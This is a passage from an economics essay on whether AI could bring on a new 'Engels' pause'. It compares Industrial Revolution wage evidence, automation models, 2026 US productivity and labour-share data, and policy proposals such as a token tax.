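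Optimists have also made mistakes. Atkinson (2025) argued in *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, that the term "Engels' pause" deserves suspicion because Engels used it. In fact, Allen coined it more than a century after Engels died. Atkinson also says that labour productivity growth reached about 0.8% a year by 1860, an error that had already appeared in an ITIF note (2020). In Crafts's paper, 0.8% is the upper estimate for total factor productivity growth, and output per worker grew by 0.92% a year between 1830 and 1860.

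Atkinson's evidence that workers gained early comes from Lindert and Williamson's *English Workers' Living Standards during the Industrial Revolution* (1983). He does not mention Feinstein's much gloomier estimates, published fifteen years later. Atkinson is right that labour's share changed little and that productivity grew slowly, at least if Crafts is right. But he also says there was too little new output for workers or owners to capture, and the owners of capital plainly captured a good deal, much of it at the landlords' expense.

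### What the averages leave out

Humphries and Weisdorf's 35% rise in annual earnings is hard to read as an equal gain in living standards, because a man who earned a third more in 1840 by working many more days was not a third better off. Annual earnings are the right measure of how a country divided its income, since GDP is also an annual figure, but they do not account for lost rest. Allen did not adjust output for a longer working year either, and he acknowledged that some of the productivity growth he reported may have come from people working harder.

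Humphries and Weisdorf's data also cover only men, so a family that lost its income from hand-spinning could look better off if the father's pay rose. Allen's workforce figures cannot be used to measure how many women lost work before 1801 either, because he had no count of workers for 1760 and assumed that the same proportion of the population worked then as in 1801.

In June 2026 Sarah O'Connor argued in the Financial Times that wage databases are the wrong place to look for lessons from the period, because the data are patchy and miss what many people at the time were fighting about. She quoted the historian E. P. Thompson, who listed health, working hours, child labour, security and independence among the issues behind the most bitter conflicts. Acemoglu and Johnson also draw on Thompson to argue that automation pushed workers into unhealthy factories where supervisors watched them closely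 and they had little control over their work.

O'Connor is right about the data, at least for wages, where estimates run from 12% to 46.5%. Her larger point is harder to apply, because wider measures of welfare do not all favour the pessimists. Lindert and Williamson considered unemployment, life expectancy and quality of life as well as pay, and still rejected the pessimists' case. Novels and workers' memoirs also can't show whether profits grew at workers' expense, because that depends on national totals. They are better evidence of what it was like to give up a loom at home for a shift in a mill, which could be a serious loss even for someone whose wages rose.

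## Could AI cause a new Engels' pause?

James Pethokoukis, an economic policy writer at the American Enterprise Institute, invoked Engels' pause in August 2025 because he feared a backlash against AI. Doug O'Laughlin, a chip industry analyst, took up the comparison in April 2026. That autumn it became a subject of policy debate in China. In September, the economists Li Jia and Zhang Dandan wrote a four-part series for Caixin on whether the pause would recur. Eastmoney's *AI时代别让“恩格斯停顿”重演* (2026) describes an October seminar that academics and government researchers held on how to avoid it.

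Whether British history is a good guide depends largely on how the pause ended. In Allen's model it ended by itself, because high profits paid for more capital, the new capital needed workers, and wages caught up with output. Li and Zhang call this the most optimistic part of Allen's story and doubt that it applies to AI.

### Machines that need no workers

More looms still needed people to run them, but Li and Zhang argue in Caixin that more computing power can directly widen the range of tasks that machines perform. They rely on a framework by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who treat production as a set of tasks, each done by either people or machines. When a machine takes over a task, the displacement effect reduces demand for labour. Cheaper production also makes people more productive in the tasks they keep (the productivity effect), and new technology can create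 tasks that people do better than machines (the reinstatement or new-task effect). Wages rise or fall depending on which effects are stronger.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, added capital accumulation to this framework. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform every task a human can. They rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them. People can do all the tasks, but machines can do only those below a threshold that rises over time. The tasks are complements, so having plenty of one does little to make up for a shortage of another.

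A small example with invented numbers shows how their model works. Suppose that an economy has 1 unit of labour (L) and 3 units of capital (K), that a unit of either does the same amount of work in an automated task, and that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. If machines can do a share s of all tasks, output is

1 ÷ (s²/K + (1 − s)²/L)

as long as s is no higher than K ÷ (K + L), which is 75% here. Beyond that point some workers have to compete with machines for the same tasks. Output is then simply K + L, and the wage is 1.

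| Tasks machines can do | Capital | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 3 | 3.0 | 2.25 |
| 75% | 3 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 6 | 6.4 | 2.56 |
| 100% | 6 | 7.0 | 1.00 |

Automation raises the wage at first. But when it spreads from 50% to 75% of tasks without any new capital, output rises by a third and the wage falls by more than half. Doubling the capital stock then lifts the wage above its earlier peak, much like the recovery Allen describes. At full automation, the wage stays at 1 however much capital the economy has, because an employer will pay a worker no more than the cost of a machine that does the same job.

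Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation. In their simulations, if machines can do everything within five or 20 years, growth is up to ten times faster than usual but wages collapse. If automation keeps advancing at its historical pace and some tasks always remain unautomated, output and wages both rise indefinitely. In the scenario closest to Engels' pause, a burst of automation, perhaps of office work, leaves harder tasks that take much longer to automate. Wages collapse, then recover once enough capital has accumulated.

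The outcome therefore depends on whether people keep enough work that machines can't do, or that society reserves for humans, as it might for judges and priests. In two extensions of the model, scarce minerals or other fixed resources worsen the outlook for wages, while automated research improves it by raising the return on everything, including labour.

Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, is more optimistic. In the paper's model, firms combine ordinary capital, labour and AI capital, and better AI raises wages as long as the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI is below a threshold. Yango puts the threshold well above standard empirical estimates of that elasticity.

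A simplified calculation, which is not Yango's, shows where such a threshold comes from. Suppose ordinary capital earns a third of income, and combines with a bundle of labour and AI in a Cobb–Douglas production function. With ordinary capital fixed, adding AI changes the wage in proportion to

(1 ÷ elasticity) − 1/3

which is positive whenever the elasticity is below 3. Most estimates of the elasticity between labour and capital in general lie between 0.5 and 1.5, so on this arithmetic wages would rise comfortably.

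But those estimates are based on older machines, which could do only part of most jobs. As AI becomes able to do more of a job, the elasticity should rise, and at full automation AI becomes a perfect substitute for labour. Yango's result is a good reason to expect wages to rise while people are still needed to work with AI, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens after that.

### Can wages rise while labour's share falls?

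Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that a falling labour share can be good for wages, though pessimists often treat it as a sign that workers are losing out. The average wage equals labour's share multiplied by output per hour. Automation reduces the share but raises output per hour, so the wage rises if the second effect is larger. They prove that, under competition and constant returns to scale, the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on capital per hour worked. If labour's share is above that level, further automation raises wages.

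They fitted a production function to US data for 1954–2019 and to data from the mid-1990s to about 2021 for Austria, Belgium, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Labour's share was above the wage-maximising level in all twelve countries. The estimated gain from reducing that share was smallest in Italy and largest in Denmark.

For the United States, they estimate that a 1% fall in labour's share (from 60% to 59.4%, say) raises the average wage by 2.4%. The share fell by about 0.1% a year over the period, which would have added 0.24% a year to wages. They therefore attribute 16% of American real wage growth to the falling share, which is their headline figure. In the other eleven countries the share rose slightly, which they calculate held wage growth back by about 6%.

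A serious weakness of these estimates is that they depend on the units used to measure capital. For wages to rise by 2.4% when labour's share falls by 1%, output per hour must rise by about 3.4%, and Autor and Kausik's formula derives that increase from the logarithm of capital per hour in dollars. Their US figure implies roughly $200 of capital per hour worked, and the logarithm of 200 is 5.3. Measured in thousands of dollars, the same capital is 0.2, which has a negative logarithm. With their other estimates unchanged, a 1% fall in labour's share would then reduce wages by about 2%. The choice of units should not determine whether automation helps workers, so the 16% figure is unreliable.

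Autor and Kausik's broader argument does not depend on that figure. American wages rose between 1954 and 2019 while labour's share of income gradually fell, so a falling share is not by itself an Engels' pause. They acknowledge, however, that if the share falls because companies gain market power, wages should fall too. Average wages can also rise while some workers become worse off and owners of capital pull further ahead.

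### A disappointing boom

An Engels' pause also requires output to rise, and Frey now doubts that AI will raise it much. In Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), he writes that computers lifted US productivity growth to about 3% a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s before the boom faded. He expects less from AI because of what he calls a verification tax. AI can make plausible mistakes, so someone with expertise has to check its work, which uses up much of the time saved.

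Frey cites a field study in which an AI assistant made customer-support staff 14% more productive, and a trial in which experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI. The programming trial tested tools from early 2025, which current models have far surpassed, so it is poor evidence about AI in late 2026. The argument about checking is stronger in law or medicine, where a person remains responsible for mistakes. Frey also warns that companies which stop training junior lawyers and analysts will eventually run short of people who can check AI's work.

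The Nobel laureate Christopher Pissarides is sceptical too. According to The Next Web's *AI won't restore an era of rapid growth*, he saw little sign of a productivity boost from AI and thought it would barely affect up to four in ten jobs.

A backlash is possible even if growth is weak. In a World Economic Forum podcast recorded at Davos in 2026, Frey said that people in a stagnant economy come to believe they can gain only at someone else's expense. He added that heavy spending on AI infrastructure is pushing up interest rates, which could squeeze public services if growth doesn't follow. He also said that companies that use AI only to automate existing work will see modest productivity growth and create few jobs, and that most long-run growth comes from new industries. On this view, the danger is that wages stagnate without a boom, which is a different problem from the one Allen described.

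### The American figures in late 2026

The Economist has suggested three signs of a real pause: output per person growing by more than 2.5% a year, weak real wages and a jump in profits. By December 2026 the United States had weak real wages and a jump in profits, but output per person was not growing that fast.

Productivity was growing at a respectable rate. Output per hour outside farming rose at an annualised rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Quarterly rates are volatile, and growth over the full year was 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Output per person, a different measure, can't have been growing at 2.5% in the second quarter, because total business output grew at an annualised rate of only 1.7%.

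It is also unclear how much of this growth comes from AI. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job-search company, noted in August that businesses were producing more with almost no extra hours. It listed AI as one possible reason, alongside general efficiency gains and better use of existing staff. Frey cites a San Francisco Federal Reserve measure that removes the effect of running people and machines harder. By that measure, productivity grew just 0.2% over the year to the end of 2025.

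In the year to the second quarter of 2026, productivity rose by 2.2% while hourly pay fell by 0.1% after consumer-price inflation, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026). Only two quarters earlier, in the fourth quarter of 2025, real hourly pay had been up 1.3% over the year. Rising consumer prices explain much of the slowdown, since pay before inflation was still growing by about 3.6% a year.

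Consumer prices can't explain the fall in labour's share, because both pay and output are measured in current dollars. The official measure covers the nonfarm business sector and begins in 1947 (Nordqvist, *U.S. businesses produced more per hour*, 2026). It fell from 53.8% in the fourth quarter of 2025 to a record low of 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). On a broader measure, pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and 2026 could be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026).

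Crosby (2026) reports in *A new low for American workers* that profits rose by 9%, or $400.9 billion, in the second quarter. She also puts labour's share at 63.9% in early 2000, so about ten of the eleven points it has lost since then had gone by the end of 2025. Much of that decline came before generative AI existed. Autor and Kausik put the fall between 1987 and 2019 at more than nine points, and list globalisation, dominant companies, weaker unions, an ageing population and earlier technology among the usual explanations. AI may have contributed to the full-point drop in the first half of 2026, but the national totals can't separate its effect from those of the older causes.

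### Young workers in exposed jobs

Evidence from particular occupations is more useful for isolating AI's effect. Using payroll data, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford found that employment in AI-exposed work had fallen mainly among people under 25, while older workers' employment had not declined. In *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, a February 2026 analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Davis adds that young people were struggling to get hired rather than losing jobs.

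Davis compared employment and wages across US industries since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Total employment grew by about 2.5%, but employment fell by 1% in the tenth of industries most exposed to AI, and by 5% in computer systems design. Average weekly pay, not adjusted for inflation, rose by 7.5% nationally, 8.5% in the most exposed industries and 16.7% in computer systems design. Part of that difference could come from firms no longer hiring low-paid beginners, which raises average pay even if nobody gets a raise. The disappearance of badly paid spinners would have raised Britain's average in the same way.

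His comparison of 205 occupations is more informative. For each one he calculated the experience premium, the extra pay that experienced workers earn over beginners. The median was 40%, with fast-food cooks below 10% and lawyers above 100%. He then estimated how wage growth changed with a one-standard-deviation increase in AI exposure:

- Where experience earned no premium, annual wage growth was 0.28 percentage points lower.
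- At the median premium it was 0.05 points lower, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect.
- Where the premium was among the top tenth, it was 0.2 points higher.

Davis argues that AI can replace knowledge learned from books but not yet judgement learned on the job. It therefore competes with beginners and helps their more experienced colleagues. All these effects are small compared with overall wage growth.

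Dodini and Smith's *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, published by the Dallas Fed in September 2026, compares occupations within the same industries in Texas. It measures exposure by the tasks for which people actually used Anthropic's Claude. By early 2025, an occupation had about 8% fewer job postings, relative to less exposed ones, for every additional ten percentage points of its tasks that AI could automate. Dodini and Smith estimate that AI reduced total online postings in the state by 2.6% in 2025.

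Comparing jobs within an industry rules out a general slump in technology hiring as the cause. But postings for exposed jobs had already fallen by 5% by the end of 2023, when far fewer firms used AI, so something else may have contributed to the early decline. Executives reported little effect on their total staff in a May 2026 Dallas Fed survey described by Hoodline (2026). Of the 313 surveyed, 66% said their firms used AI. Among those users, 10% said it had reduced their need for workers and 76% reported no change.

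If AI is causing these losses, they resemble the displacement of the weavers in Frey's account more than the stagnant average wages in Allen's. The losses are concentrated in one group, and most other workers' wages have held up.

### Britain in 1800 and rich countries today

Population growth is the biggest difference between then and now for Allen's explanation, since the pause disappears from his model without it. American women now have about 1.6 children each, according to Yango, well below the replacement level, and longer retirements encourage saving, which adds to the capital stock. By Allen's reasoning, both the low birth rate and the extra saving should protect wages. But AI could have the same effect as population growth, because software that does a person's job adds to the labour supply much as an extra worker would.

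AI is also spreading far faster than steam did. Yango notes that most people had adopted generative AI within three years of its release, and that private AI investment in the United States reached about $286 billion in 2025. Li and Zhang think modern capital markets could end a shortage of computing power much sooner than Britain ended its shortage of capital. They also point out that chips wear out or become obsolete quickly, electricity is a bottleneck, and a few owners may collect the returns. Fast adoption gives displaced workers less time to adjust than the weavers had, since the weavers' trade took decades to disappear.

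Frey puts most weight on politics. Workers today can vote, whereas few British workers could during the original Engels' pause, so he expects democracies to correct their course sooner. He said at Davos that the benefits of the factory system took around seven decades to reach the broader population. But he cautioned that democratic correction can be slow. In the United States, it took decades for public anger at Gilded Age monopolies to produce a professional civil service and antitrust law.

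Unions and welfare states are harder to compare. Parliament banned unions from 1799 to 1824. Wang Song of China's Central Party School argued at the October seminar that collective bargaining helped end the historical pause, along with new kinds of work and the gains that rich countries extracted from poorer ones. Unions are legal today but have lost bargaining power in many countries. Modern unemployment insurance and pensions protect people better than the poor law did, but governments rely heavily on wage taxes to fund them, and that revenue would shrink just as more people needed help.

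### Proposals made in the pause's name

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, cite Engels' pause to support a token tax, a surcharge on the use of AI models. Tokens are the fragments of text by which AI companies usually measure and bill use. A 10% tax would bring the government 10 cents for every $1 a customer spends on tokens. Cloud-computing companies would check the token counts, and governments would collect the tax where people use AI rather than where its developer is based, so countries without AI companies would also benefit.

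Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption and exempt sales between businesses, to avoid discouraging investment. This exemption makes the design flawed as a remedy for displacement, because a company that replaced its clerks with AI would pay no token tax on the replacement. The tax could still raise money from consumers' use of AI.

Speakers at the Chinese seminar proposed retraining, support for small firms and clearer rules on who profits from public data. Wei Qijia of the State Information Center suggested that governments limit unnecessary replacement of workers where it brings no benefit to society, while Zhao Wen of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wanted a longer transition. Korinek and Suh's model gives some support for a slower pace. In the model, delaying automation on the way to AGI could bring workers large gains, but with a growing loss of output.

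Zhang Yi (2026), the chief economist of a Chinese securities firm, makes some of the most concrete proposals in *人工智能浪潮下，如何避免“恩格斯停顿”？*, a commentary for the portal China.org.cn. He wants industries that use AI heavily to negotiate pay rises linked to productivity and to take some of the gains as shorter or more flexible hours. He also wants regular figures on productivity and real wages for each industry, so that a gap between them would be visible early. The commentary wrongly credits Allen's figures of 46% and 12% to Engels.
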